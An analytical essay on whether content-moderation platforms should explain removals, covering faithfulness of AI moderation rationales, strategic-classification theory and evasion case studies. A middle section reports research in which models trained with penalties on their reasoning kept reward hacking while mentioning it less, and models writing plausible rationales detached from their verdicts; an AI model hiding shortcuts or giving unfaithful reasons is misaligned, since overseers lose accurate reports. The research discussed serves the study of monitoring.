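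The test has two weaknesses. If either of two passages would have been enough for removal, blanking out one leaves the score high, although both are real reasons. The formula also ignores whether a passage raised or lowered the score, so a quotation that lowered it can count as faithful evidence of hate. A platform could still run a version of this test before sending a notice, without telling anyone the score. Outsiders usually can't run it because they lack access to the classifier.

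Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, examined guardrail models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The models sometimes identified a harmful intent and then returned a "safe" verdict, or reasoned that something was permissible and then blocked it. The researchers scored whether each rationale applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. Verdicts were less accurate where the combined score was lower.

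Such contradictions would help a user who could see them. If a trace concludes that the nurse's post is medical discussion but the verdict is still removal, she has an excellent appeal. But a company could remove the contradictions without making the reasons faithful. Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the correct verdicts, had it write rationales for training, and kept those that fitted the policy and the verdict. They acknowledge that a model trained on such examples may write plausible rationales while reaching its verdicts through a partly separate internal process, so they added a second stage of training to connect the two. The full method reduced contradictions in both directions. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for detecting harmful prompts was 81.6, only slightly above the 80.8 of the best earlier guardrail they tested.

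### Experiments on hidden influences

Outside moderation, researchers often plant an influence, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models gave answers based on social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes. According to the literature review in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced them.

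The rate depends heavily on the model and on the type of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. It also describes a test in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A platform that checked only one kind of influence could therefore badly misjudge how faithful its notices were.

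The strongest evidence in favour of written reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helped an observer predict the model's behaviour. The explanations did help, and they contained information the observer could not have obtained from the model's inputs and outputs alone, although some were highly misleading. The nurse needs a similar kind of prediction, because she wants to know whether her post would stay up without the figures. A reason could omit several minor causes and still answer that question.

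*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuited to models' explanations of their own decisions. The same model can answer differently from one run to the next, and asking it for an explanation can change the answer. If a platform asks its model for a reason only after an appeal, the model may therefore explain a new decision rather than the original one. The platform would do better to save the reason the model wrote when it removed the post.

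Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. If moderation models develop the same way, a reasoning trace could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out most of what led to the verdict.

### An appeal against the wrong reason

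Suppose the nurse's post includes a photograph of counterfeit pills to help readers recognise them. An image classifier flags the photograph and the platform automatically removes the post, but the notice cites her figures in micrograms. She appeals, explaining that the figures are a warning.

An appeal can succeed even if it rebuts a reason that played no part in the removal, because a good reviewer looks at the whole post, sees that it is medical advice and restores it. But nobody has discovered that the photograph triggered the removal, so the next clinic to use it will lose its post too.

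The outcome is worse if the platform just runs the same classifier again, because her explanation doesn't change the photograph and the score stays the same. A hurried human reviewer might accept her point about the figures and still uphold the removal because of the pills, which she never discussed. If she doesn't appeal, she may delete the figures and post the rest again. The platform then removes that version too. She has taken out the most useful part of the warning and may now have two violations on her account.

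A researcher who counted such notices would also blame the rule on drug instructions for the mistakes of an image classifier.

The notice would be accurate if a person or a reasoning model had reviewed the flagged post, ignored the photograph and removed the post because of the figures. The photograph would then be only the reason the platform reviewed the post. To write accurate notices, a platform has to record the step at which it made the decision and give the reason used at that step.

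### How an audience can change a rationale

People who know that others will judge their reasons may give the ones that sound best. Training can have a similar effect on a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

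According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

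The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less reliable but was still of some use. A developer who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

Training a model without directly evaluating its reasoning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, removes one cause of unfaithful reasoning but perhaps not all of them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes runs that instead penalised a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) uses an analysis of incentives to argue that rewards can favour motivated reasoning even when they don't directly evaluate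 the reasoning.

Google's result carries over to published moderation reasons only in part. Publishing a notice does not retrain the model that wrote it, so a company would also have to train the model on readers' reactions, for example by rewarding notices that led to fewer appeals. The model might then learn to cite whichever rule users are least likely to dispute, whether or not it caused the removal. Appeals would fall, and the company could mistake this for better moderation. This is a prediction from Google's run, which did not involve notices to users.

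A company can reduce the risk by training separate models to make decisions and write notices. It can then reward notices for being clear and polite, without applying those rewards to the decision model's trace, and check each notice against that trace. It could also score notices by masking the facts they cite, as Hu and Lee did with quotations, because a reason that only pleases users would score badly.

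Companies feel pressure from their audience even without training. A lawyer worried about complaints will prefer a sentence too general to prove false, which may be one reason Facebook cited the same section of its terms for every violation.

### Reasons given after the fact

Defenders of imperfect explanations can reply that people also explain their decisions after making them. A judge may form a view during the hearing and work out the legal grounds while writing the opinion, and an official may ask a colleague to draft the reasons for a decision already taken. Nobody can inspect the judge's mind, so the appeal court asks whether the written reasons support the result. On this view, the nurse needs a reason that would justify the removal, and the platform should restore her post if it can't give one. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concedes that a fluent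 rationale can help communicate a possible reason, but not that the rationale has identified what caused the decision.

A stated reason can also bind later decisions, even if it did not cause the first one. An image classifier caused the removal of the nurse's warning, but suppose the platform tells her that amounts in micrograms count as instructions even in a warning. If the platform then leaves up a similar warning from a hospital, she can demand that it treat the two alike. If she wins on the grounds that overdose warnings are medical discussion, the next clinic can cite her case.

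Courts can make reasons binding because they publish their opinions and lawyers compare them. A private notice to one nurse binds a platform much less. A classifier trained on labelled examples will also repeat its mistake regardless of the notice, and OpenAI points out that changing the policy behind such a classifier requires retraining it. With a model that reads the policy, the platform could add the sentence "Overdose warnings may state amounts" and apply it to the next post. The third design therefore makes it easier for a platform to keep to its stated reasons, even if the model's traces are not entirely faithful.

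The law also limits the comparison with officials. Since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, American federal courts have judged an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. A platform that changed its reason during the nurse's appeal would be doing what that rule forbids agencies to do.

Justification is also not enough for someone investigating unequal treatment. Suppose two clinics post the same warning, one in English and one in Arabic, and the platform removes only the Arabic version, citing the amounts. If the cited rule fits both posts, it can't explain why only one was removed. A researcher would have to learn what in the post triggered the classifier, for instance by translating the removed post into English and running it through the system again.

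## The argument that disclosure enables evasion

A researcher who learns what triggered the classifier can test it for bias, but a dealer who learns the same thing can change his post and keep selling. The case for secrecy rests on four premises:

1. Adversarial users read the reasons.
2. The reasons tell them something they could not cheaply learn otherwise.
3. They can change the form of a post without giving up its substance.
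4. The platform cannot adapt as fast as they can.

If any of these is false, disclosure does little extra harm. Governments and companies often make this argument but rarely specify the harms and benefits it implies, as Cofone and Strandburg (2019) observe in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*.

### Objections to the premises

Many people who break the rules will never study an explanation of a moderation decision. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who thought that most criminals are not bright enough to outwit the police, but that the most dangerous terrorists will use any information they get. Something similar is probably true online, where a man who runs fifty accounts for a living will compare the notices he receives, unlike a teenager who insults a classmate. If the few people who study the notices share what they learn, many others may be able to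 evade moderation too.

A more serious objection is that adversarial users can learn the same things by trial and error. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, warn that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Even an unexplained restriction gives users some information. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, found that players tested the limits of a game's chat filter after it masked their words.

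How much secrecy protects depends on what the platform is hiding. A spammer who knows that a limit lies between 1 and 1,000 links a day can find it in ten tries by halving the range each time. A classifier that combines thousands of features is much harder to work out, and he may lose an account with each failed attempt. *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose which facts about themselves to reveal to an algorithm designed to predict another fact. Information about how the algorithm worked helped them see correlations they otherwise missed. An explanation can therefore help an adversarial user a lot when the pattern isn't obvious.

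Some features are hard to change without defeating the purpose of the post. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware, which is pointless without the link. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of foreign trolls in Korea, found that the rhetorical cues its detector used were also associated with greater visibility, so trolls who toned them down might reach fewer people. This is an inference from a correlation, since the study did not observe trolls changing their rhetoric to avoid detection. A drug dealer has a similar problem, because a name for fentanyl that no moderator recognises may also confuse his customers, but he needs far fewer people to understand him than a troll does.

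The hardest premise to assess is whether the platform can keep up. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation. One said that coded language can evolve faster than people can detect it, and another that a scammer with three days before enforcement may well decide the scam is worth the effort. But a platform sees every account, while the dealer sees only his own. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *The algorithm game*, describe a continuing cycle in which people adapt to an algorithm and its operators then correct it. A platform can change a link limit in minutes, but it may need weeks to collect and label enough examples of new slang.

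### Prohibitions and proxies

How much a reason helps an adversarial user depends largely on whether it names the conduct the platform wants to stop or a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to accompany that conduct. A spammer learns nothing useful from reading that the platform bans fraud, but if he reads that 100 links a day trigger a review, he can post 99 and continue the fraud.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the proxy is loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, people can alter it in practice, and altering it leads to a wrong decision. A link count used as a proxy for fraud meets all three conditions.

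The last condition separates the nurse from the dealer even when they do the same thing. Suppose both learn that the classifier reacts to numerals beside drug names and write their numbers out as words. Both posts stay up, but only the dealer has evaded the filter, because his post should have come down. The nurse has corrected the platform's mistake, since her post should have been allowed from the start.

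The four layers of rationale differ in how much they reveal about proxies. Published rules mostly state what is prohibited, but some are themselves proxies, such as the minimum account age that many Reddit forums require. A spammer can meet that requirement by opening accounts and waiting.

A dealer learns nothing new from a case reason such as "Your post offers fentanyl for sale". But a platform can include a proxy in the notice, such as "because you posted more than 100 links today", and someone who collects fifty case reasons may be able to infer a proxy that appears in none of them.

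Moderation systems nearly always detect violations through a proxy for what the rule prohibits. A reasoning trace mixes the rule with the proxy. For example, a remark that the model could not confirm the author was a nurse would suggest to a drug dealer that a convincing claim to be a nurse might help evade moderation.

Users who change their behavior to stay barely within a rule are not always evading it. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, 2025) model users who gain attention by joining a harmful trend and who tone down their posts just enough to pass the filter. They count this as a benefit and recommend setting the threshold where much of the content lies close to it. Their advice makes sense if the filter's score measures harm, because a post just inside the limit is then milder than the one its author wanted to write. Likewise, if the platform's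 real concern is that accounts flood other people's feeds, a user who cuts back to 99 links has complied. The advice fails if the score measures a proxy that the author can change without reducing the harm.

### A small model of evasion

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant reads it and can change his features before Jury classifies him. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected. Changing his features can reduce his payoff, and he makes a change only if the reduction is less than 2. Jury's goal is to classify him correctly based on his original features.

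Suppose that, left alone, every spammer would post at least 100 links a day and every honest user fewer than 100. Giving up a link costs anyone 0.05, so people will give up at most 39 links to get through. The platform considers a limit of 99 links and a stricter limit of 60:

| Limit | Users know the limit | Users have no idea of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 99 links | Spammers who wanted to post 100 to 138 links cut back and get through | The platform makes no mistakes |
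| 60 links | The platform makes no mistakes, but some honest users have to cut back | The platform blocks honest users who post 61 to 99 links |

The published limit of 60 works because a spammer who wants to post 100 links would have to give up 40, a loss of exactly 2, which is not worth it. An honest user with 99 links has to give up only 39, a loss of 1.95, so she cuts back and stays. A platform that anticipates evasion can therefore publish its limit and still be accurate. However, the limit that makes this possible also restricts honest users, since someone who wanted to share 80 links has to drop 20.

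The example also depends on how much the spammer loses by changing his behaviour. If he can spread his links over ten accounts without losing anything, neither limit stops him. The theory therefore supports publishing a feature when the adversarial user would have to give up something he wants to change it. It gives little reason to publish features based on wording, which he can change without giving up anything.

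Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assigned rough costs, based on lost revenue, to the changes a spammer might make. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

### When secrecy backfires

The worst result for honest users in the example comes from setting the strict limit and then hiding it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this combination. They considered a firm that builds a classifier to withstand gaming by people who know it, but keeps it secret, so that people have to guess how it works from the results their acquaintances got. They defined the price of opacity as:

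Price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the firm's classifier and f̂ is the users' guess. The first term is the firm's error rate when users respond to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real classifier. If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing its classifier. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues as the first to show that the price can be positive.

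They estimated how much secrecy raises the error rate, using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper and simulated borrowers. Secrecy added about nine percentage points when borrowers had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still added about four when each had seen 4,096. Many people change their applications only as much as they think they need to pass, so a slightly wrong guess about the rule can get them refused. Secrecy particularly harmed qualified borrowers. One simulated borrower would have got her loan with her original application, but she changed it because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she was refused too.

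The price of opacity can also be negative, and may be for a moderation classifier. Ghalme's firm had prepared for informed users and then kept them uninformed. A platform that trains its classifier on ordinary labelled posts has not prepared this way, so it is closer to the example's limit of 99, where secrecy helps for as long as it lasts. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) starts from the case where secrecy helps. It defines the "price of transparency" as the designer's cost when users know the algorithm divided by the cost when they don't.

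Filters rarely stay secret, and people who know only an old version may be harder to predict than people who know the current one. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analysed what happens when people respond to a weighted average of past versions. In some settings, hiding the current version multiplies the filter's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the longer people remember old versions. If γ is 0.9, the number is ten times as high. In other settings, the multiplier is the number of different starting points that people can make look the same.

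These are worst cases, and Shao and colleagues assume that some classifier would make no mistakes once everyone had responded to it. Such a classifier probably does not exist for posts about fentanyl, because a warning and an advertisement can share most of their words. The result still undermines the idea that hiding a classifier can only help its owner.

### When openness makes decisions more accurate

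Openness can also lead people to improve the features that matter. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer who sees two features of each applicant. One is causal, so improving it makes the applicant more productive. The other only correlates with talent, and anyone who knows about it can fake it with almost no effort. If the employer publishes the algorithm, less talented applicants fake the second feature and it stops being informative. Talented applicants then have to improve the causal feature more to stand out. Under a broad set of conditions the employer gains, and in some cases the algorithm predicts better than it did when it was secret. Applicants are often worse off because they have to make the extra effort.

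Something similar might happen on a platform that had been leaving up posts about drugs if they came from old accounts. Once the platform published this, dealers would buy old accounts, and clinics would have to distinguish themselves by improving their posts, for instance by explaining how to give naloxone. The analogy is loose, though, because Wang's employer can profit from hiring a less talented applicant who has made himself more productive, whereas a platform gains nothing from a dealer who pastes naloxone advice under his price list.

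The newest theory suggests that partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or full secrecy. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models a system that announces several possible classifiers and uses one of them. In a test on synthetic data, a classifier that didn't account for gaming was 62.9% accurate, while a fully public one that anticipated gaming was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when users knew only that the real classifier was one of two, and to 99.2% when it was one of three. Announcing the features and hiding only the threshold can discourage some gaming, but it cannot raise the best accuracy the system could attain.

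Hikri and Rosenfeld designed the data to show how ambiguity can help, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real platforms. They also assume that users change their features only if doing so guarantees acceptance under every announced classifier. An applicant with one chance at a job might be that cautious, but a spammer with a thousand accounts won't be, because he can try a different guess with each and make money if a tenth of them survive.

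### Security through obscurity

Outside the mathematical literature, the dispute often centres on a comparison with computer security. In *Content moderation is a security problem*, published on Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that platforms rely on "security through obscurity", a defence that works only while attackers don't understand it. Capable attackers figure it out anyway, and then they know its flaws but the people it should protect do not. Committed trolls, he writes, have all day to open throwaway accounts and test the rules. Once they know exactly what the rules forbid, they can stay just within them, goad a victim into breaking them, and report her to the moderators.

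Muffett, who wrote software at Facebook that provided signals for detecting abuse, replies in *Abuse Prevention is Tradecraft* that Facebook already publishes its rules at great length. It keeps secret the "tells", a poker term for the small habits that give a player away, and these tells change from week to week. He calls this information asymmetry and compares it to keeping a password secret, which isn't security through obscurity. He adds that abuse detection combines many uncertain signals and doesn't produce a simple yes or no. He expects that publishing the details would cause a surge in abuse, followed by demands for digital identity cards and other state controls.

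Muffett is right that the comparison with cryptography fails. Experts can publish an encryption method because its safety depends on a key that is practically impossible to guess and easy to replace. A spam filter has no separate key, so a spammer who knows its features and thresholds can work out in advance which messages will pass. But his password comparison has a similar flaw, since the owner of a leaked password can choose any new one, while a platform can only choose signals that accompany abuse.

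Doctorow's best point is about victims, and it supports disclosing rules and the reasons for individual decisions. A woman provoked by a troll needs to know what the platform forbids and which of her replies broke the rule, but she doesn't need the detection threshold. As a first step, Doctorow recommends the Santa Clara Principles, which are mostly about rules, notices and appeals. Muffett doesn't object to published rules, so he and Doctorow disagree mostly about detection signals. Neither offers data on how much abuse follows when a platform reveals those signals. Muffett observes that signals change weekly, which weakens his case a little, because retired signals should be fairly safe to publish.

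### Corrected mistakes against successful evasions

The theory shows that disclosure can help or hurt, so a platform has to compare the size of the benefit with the size of the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform restricts 1,000 posts. Ordinary users wrote 950 of them, and the platform restricted 95 of those by mistake. Adversarial users wrote the other 50.

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
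|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful restrictions corrected (of 95) | 20%, or 19 | 40%, or 38 | 19 more |
| Adversarial users who then evade successfully (of 50) | 10%, or 5 | 14%, or 7 | 2 more |

Let W be the harm of one uncorrected wrongful restriction and E the harm of one successful evasion. Giving reasons does more good than harm if 19W is greater than 2E, that is, if a successful evasion is less than 9.5 times as harmful as an uncorrected wrongful restriction.

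The result depends heavily on the number of ordinary users. Giving reasons raises the evasion rate by two fifths in this example, but there are so few adversarial users that only two more people evade. If adversarial users had written 500 of the 1,000 posts, and the platform had still wrongly restricted a tenth of ordinary users' posts, giving reasons would correct 10 more mistakes and allow 20 more evasions. It would then do more good than harm only if an evasion were less than half as harmful as a wrongful restriction.

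The calculation also assumes that evaders don't share their methods. If each of the two new evaders teaches his method to nine others, disclosure causes 20 extra evasions and the break-even point falls from 9.5 to 0.95. The calculation also leaves out the people who follow the rules better after reading a reason and the mistakes that outside researchers find, both of which favor disclosure.

Platforms are in the best position to measure these rates, but they are not neutral. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision-maker can respond to gaming with secrecy or by investing in an algorithm that is harder to game, and that its interests may not match society's. Secrecy is usually cheaper and also hides mistakes, so a company has a motive to overestimate evasion.

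Each layer of disclosure needs its own calculation. Suppose the platform already gives case reasons and is considering adding the detection signal. A score helps the dealer more than the nurse, so the share of mistakes corrected might rise only from 40% to 42%, or 1.9 more corrections, while evasion rises from 14% to 30%, or 8 more evasions. Adding the signal is worthwhile only if an evasion is less than about a quarter as harmful as a wrongful restriction, which might be true for a filter that targets off-topic posts but is very unlikely for one that targets drug sales.

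The kind of harm matters even more. A spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds of many people's time. If that is half as bad as an ordinary wrongful restriction, publishing reasons prevents 19 units of harm and causes one. If a dealer in counterfeit pills does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary wrongful restriction, publishing reasons still prevents 19 units but causes 2,000.

But wrongful restrictions also do more harm when the subject is serious. A platform that counts the deaths a dealer might cause should also count those that the nurse's overdose warning might have prevented. If wrongly removing such a warning is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary wrongful removal, the ratio drops from 1,000 to 10, and the benefits of disclosure almost equal its harms.

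Secrecy also suits some kinds of content better than others for a reason unrelated to evasion. Kominers and Shapiro (2024), in *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies*, model an audience that doesn't know the moderator's policy and may not trust its motives. Blocking still works if the message contains something people need in order to do harm, such as an official's home address, because even a suspicious reader doesn't have the address. It can backfire if the message harms by persuading people. A reader who sees that a platform has blocked a claim about dangerous food may conclude that the claim is true.

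As with the address, the possible harm from instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands outweighs the other figures. If one evasion is a million times as harmful as a wrongful restriction, and giving reasons still corrects 19 more mistakes per 1,000 restrictions, then giving reasons does more good than harm only if it causes fewer than one extra evasion in about 53 million restrictions. No platform could measure a rate that low, so platforms would have to judge from the content of each reason whether it could help anyone evade the rules. For example, a would-be poisoner would learn nothing new from a notice that the platform forbids instructions for making nerve gas.

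## What adversarial users have done with disclosed rules

Users evade moderation on every platform that removes content, whether or not the platform explains its decisions. A dealer whose posts keep disappearing will change them even if he never receives a notice. A case of evasion counts against disclosure only if more forbidden content got through than would have if the platform had enforced the same rule without disclosing anything.

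Suppose a platform that used to ignore drug sales starts deleting them without notices, and 30% of dealers' posts soon survive in disguise. If notices explaining the deletions would have raised that share to 34%, disclosure would account for four percentage points. A researcher who compared the platform before enforcement, when dealers had no need for disguise, with the platform after it began deleting posts and explaining why would find a rise of 34 points and might attribute all of it to the notices.

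Evasion must also succeed to count against disclosure, because a failed attempt does the platform little harm. The evaders must also have learned something from the disclosure that they could not have seen for themselves.

### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

In early 2012, after press coverage of online communities that promote eating disorders, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest announced that they would limit such content. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and put warnings in front of others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) analyzed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users moved to misspelled versions of the restricted tags, which became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15 to 30% higher in the communities that used the misspelled tags. Posts under these tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than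 posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

This is strong evidence that people evaded the restriction but weak evidence about the effect of disclosure. Anyone who searched for a blocked tag could see that the search had failed, so Instagram could hardly have kept the block secret. Tags that Instagram quietly ranked lower without blocking would have made a useful comparison.

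Georgia Tech adds in the full headline of its press release that banning words "makes it worse", which the data don't establish. People who bothered to learn a new spelling were probably more committed to begin with, which could explain both the higher engagement and the darker content, even if the ban had shrunk the community as a whole.

Some of the misspelling may not have been evasion. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. It notes that distinctive language helps a group build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. One changed letter is enough to get past a list of blocked words, so a second or third change probably has some other purpose.

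Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable, so users would have had no block to get around, and showing links to support organisations on the results page.

### Coded words and imagined rules

"Algospeak" is coded wording people use when they think an algorithm will suppress the ordinary word, such as "unalived" for "killed". BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny keeping lists of banned words. In August 2025, thousands of Americans posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant the protests against immigration raids. The linguist Adam Aleksic said there was no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. The code made the videos more popular because viewers enjoyed being in on it, and the videos' popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

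The platforms allowed coverage of the protests, so the people who used coded words to discuss them were not evading any rule. A researcher who treated coded words as evasion would still have counted them.

Nobody has measured what share of algospeak comes from harmless users, but one study gives a rough idea. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) analysed the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos retelling film plots from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels had disguised words by replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters, though only 15% of the videos contained such a word. Creators disguised words for killing most often, in 5.5% of uses.

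Zhao then restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial checkers that creators use before posting. The creators had disguised 171 words in the sample, and neither checker flagged 110 of them (64%). The checkers also raised about 4,000 flags on words that the creators had not disguised. These tools are not Douyin's own filter, and they may flag too much because that makes them look useful, so 64% is not the share of disguises that were unnecessary. But the results suggest that creators were often guessing, and that their guesses did not match the checkers' results.

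Douyin has tried telling creators the real rules. It published lists of allowed and discouraged wording for people who sell on the platform. Its vice-president, Liang Li, said that the restrictions did not apply to ordinary users and that the need for a code word for money was a rumour. Creators kept disguising words anyway, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust. A general denial may convince few people who have seen their own videos fail without explanation.

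A reason specific to the case might be more useful to users than a vague notice. The comedian Alex Pearlman told the BBC that TikTok removed several of his videos about Jeffrey Epstein in one day without showing him which sentence had broken a rule, and then rejected his appeals. He had to guess what was wrong, and started using a code name for Epstein, "the Island Man". If TikTok had identified the sentence, he could have changed it or argued about it.

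Rumours of censorship are also hard for outsiders to disprove. In early 2026, after TikTok changed owners and had an outage, users accused it of suppressing political posts. Michigan Public (2026) reports that researchers found no evidence of systematic censorship in public data, but could not rule out a small number of hidden removals or examine the claim that TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages.

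Guessing at moderation rules burdens some users more than others. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) describes research in which TikTok users of all backgrounds altered their language, but those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2025) reports a survey of 627 British users, in which marginalised users often felt censored for content that broke no rule. Both studies concern what users believe, and neither could check whether TikTok had restricted them.

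One comparison in Zhao's data suggests that creators evaded a disclosed rule. Chinese law bans superlatives such as "the best" in advertising, and Douyin enforces the ban. Creators disguised superlatives 3.0% of the time in videos that contained an advertisement, and 2.2% of the time in other videos the same channels posted the same day. A creator who wanted to comply would have dropped the claim instead of respelling it.

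The difference is small, though, and only 498 videos contained advertisements. Some of the disguised superlatives may have described the film rather than the product. Douyin also warns sellers about medical wording, but creators disguised medical words about equally often with and without an advertisement. They disguised words about drugs and poison less than half as often in videos with advertisements. If published warnings reliably taught people to evade, creators should have disguised medical words more often in the videos with advertisements too.

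### QAnon and Facebook's image reader

In 2018 Facebook published details of Rosetta, software that reads the text inside images to detect hateful memes and known hoaxes. "Q", the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, posted links to news articles about it. Followers then made memes with lettering they hoped the software could not read. WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI* describes this as apparently good evidence for the companies' case against disclosure, because the conspiracy theorists did not seem to have tried to evade the tool before.

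Of the public examples, this one links an evasion attempt most closely to a disclosure, since the followers had read about Rosetta and acted within about a week. But it is an anecdote, and nobody established whether the altered memes got past the software or how seriously anyone had tested them. The disclosure was also about how a detection system works, so the episode is not an argument against telling users which rule they broke.

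Other users had found the same weakness without help, including the drug sellers who were already putting their contact details inside images.

Tarleton Gillespie, the researcher who reviewed YouTube's removal figures, told WIRED that attacks show designers how to strengthen a system, and that a system shielded from them may fail when it matters most. This is true of attacks the designers notice. The QAnon memes were easy to notice because people posted them on a public forum, where a journalism intern spotted them, but a dealer who finds a wording that gets past moderation will keep quiet about it. Even when a company notices an attack, it has to retrain the model, which can take from a few minutes to a few weeks, the computer scientist Carl Vondrick told WIRED.

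### Reasons for suspected spammers

Some companies routinely explain their decisions to people they suspect of abuse. When a reviewer at Google decides that a website breaks its spam policies, Google takes a "manual action" against the site, which can lower its ranking or remove it from search results. The owner can look up which policy the site was found to break and how to fix the problem, and can then request a review. Google's *Manual actions report* gives the example of code that hijacks the browser's back button. The owner has to remove the code before asking for a review, and repeated violations can bring further penalties.

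Google's *View manual webspam actions in Webmaster Tools* (2013) introduced a page where website owners can check for manual webspam actions against their sites. Google said owners had often asked for this, and hoped it would reassure the great majority, who had nothing to worry about, and help the rest fix their sites faster.

Notices seem to produce requests for review. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Charts “Manual Actions” Against Spam In Search For First Time*, requests peaked in the last week of October 2010, when Google started sending more messages about manual actions. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was receiving about 5,000 requests a week in 2013. Google had just restricted requests to owners with a manual action against their site, and its staff disagreed about whether the number would jump. Google's chart of the requests did not show how many succeeded.

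The number of manual actions has fallen while Google has continued to explain them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Spam Report* (2019) gives 6 million messages for 2017 and about 4 million for 2018, and its *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021) gives 2.9 million for 2020. Google credits algorithms that dealt with more of the spam automatically, so the decline doesn't show that the explanations reformed anyone. But if the notices had helped spammers a great deal, Google would have had good reason to make them vaguer. They may do little harm because they mostly name the forbidden conduct itself, so a site owner who removes the hijacking code, for example, has complied whatever his motives.

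Apple reviews apps before they reach its App Store, and developers can fix and resubmit apps it rejects. In 2025, Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions and rejected over 2 million, including 1.2 million new apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). In 2024, Apple approved 295,109 apps that it had at first rejected, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

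Each of those developers could learn from a rejection and try again. Most probably fixed a real fault, but some may have hidden it better, and MacRumors notes that fraudulent apps still sometimes get past review. Apple could check how many of the 295,109 apps it later removed for fraud. Even a high number would not show that detailed reasons help developers evade review, because those who fail the first review are probably less honest than those who pass. Apple would have to compare rejected developers who received a detailed reason with similar ones who received a vague one.

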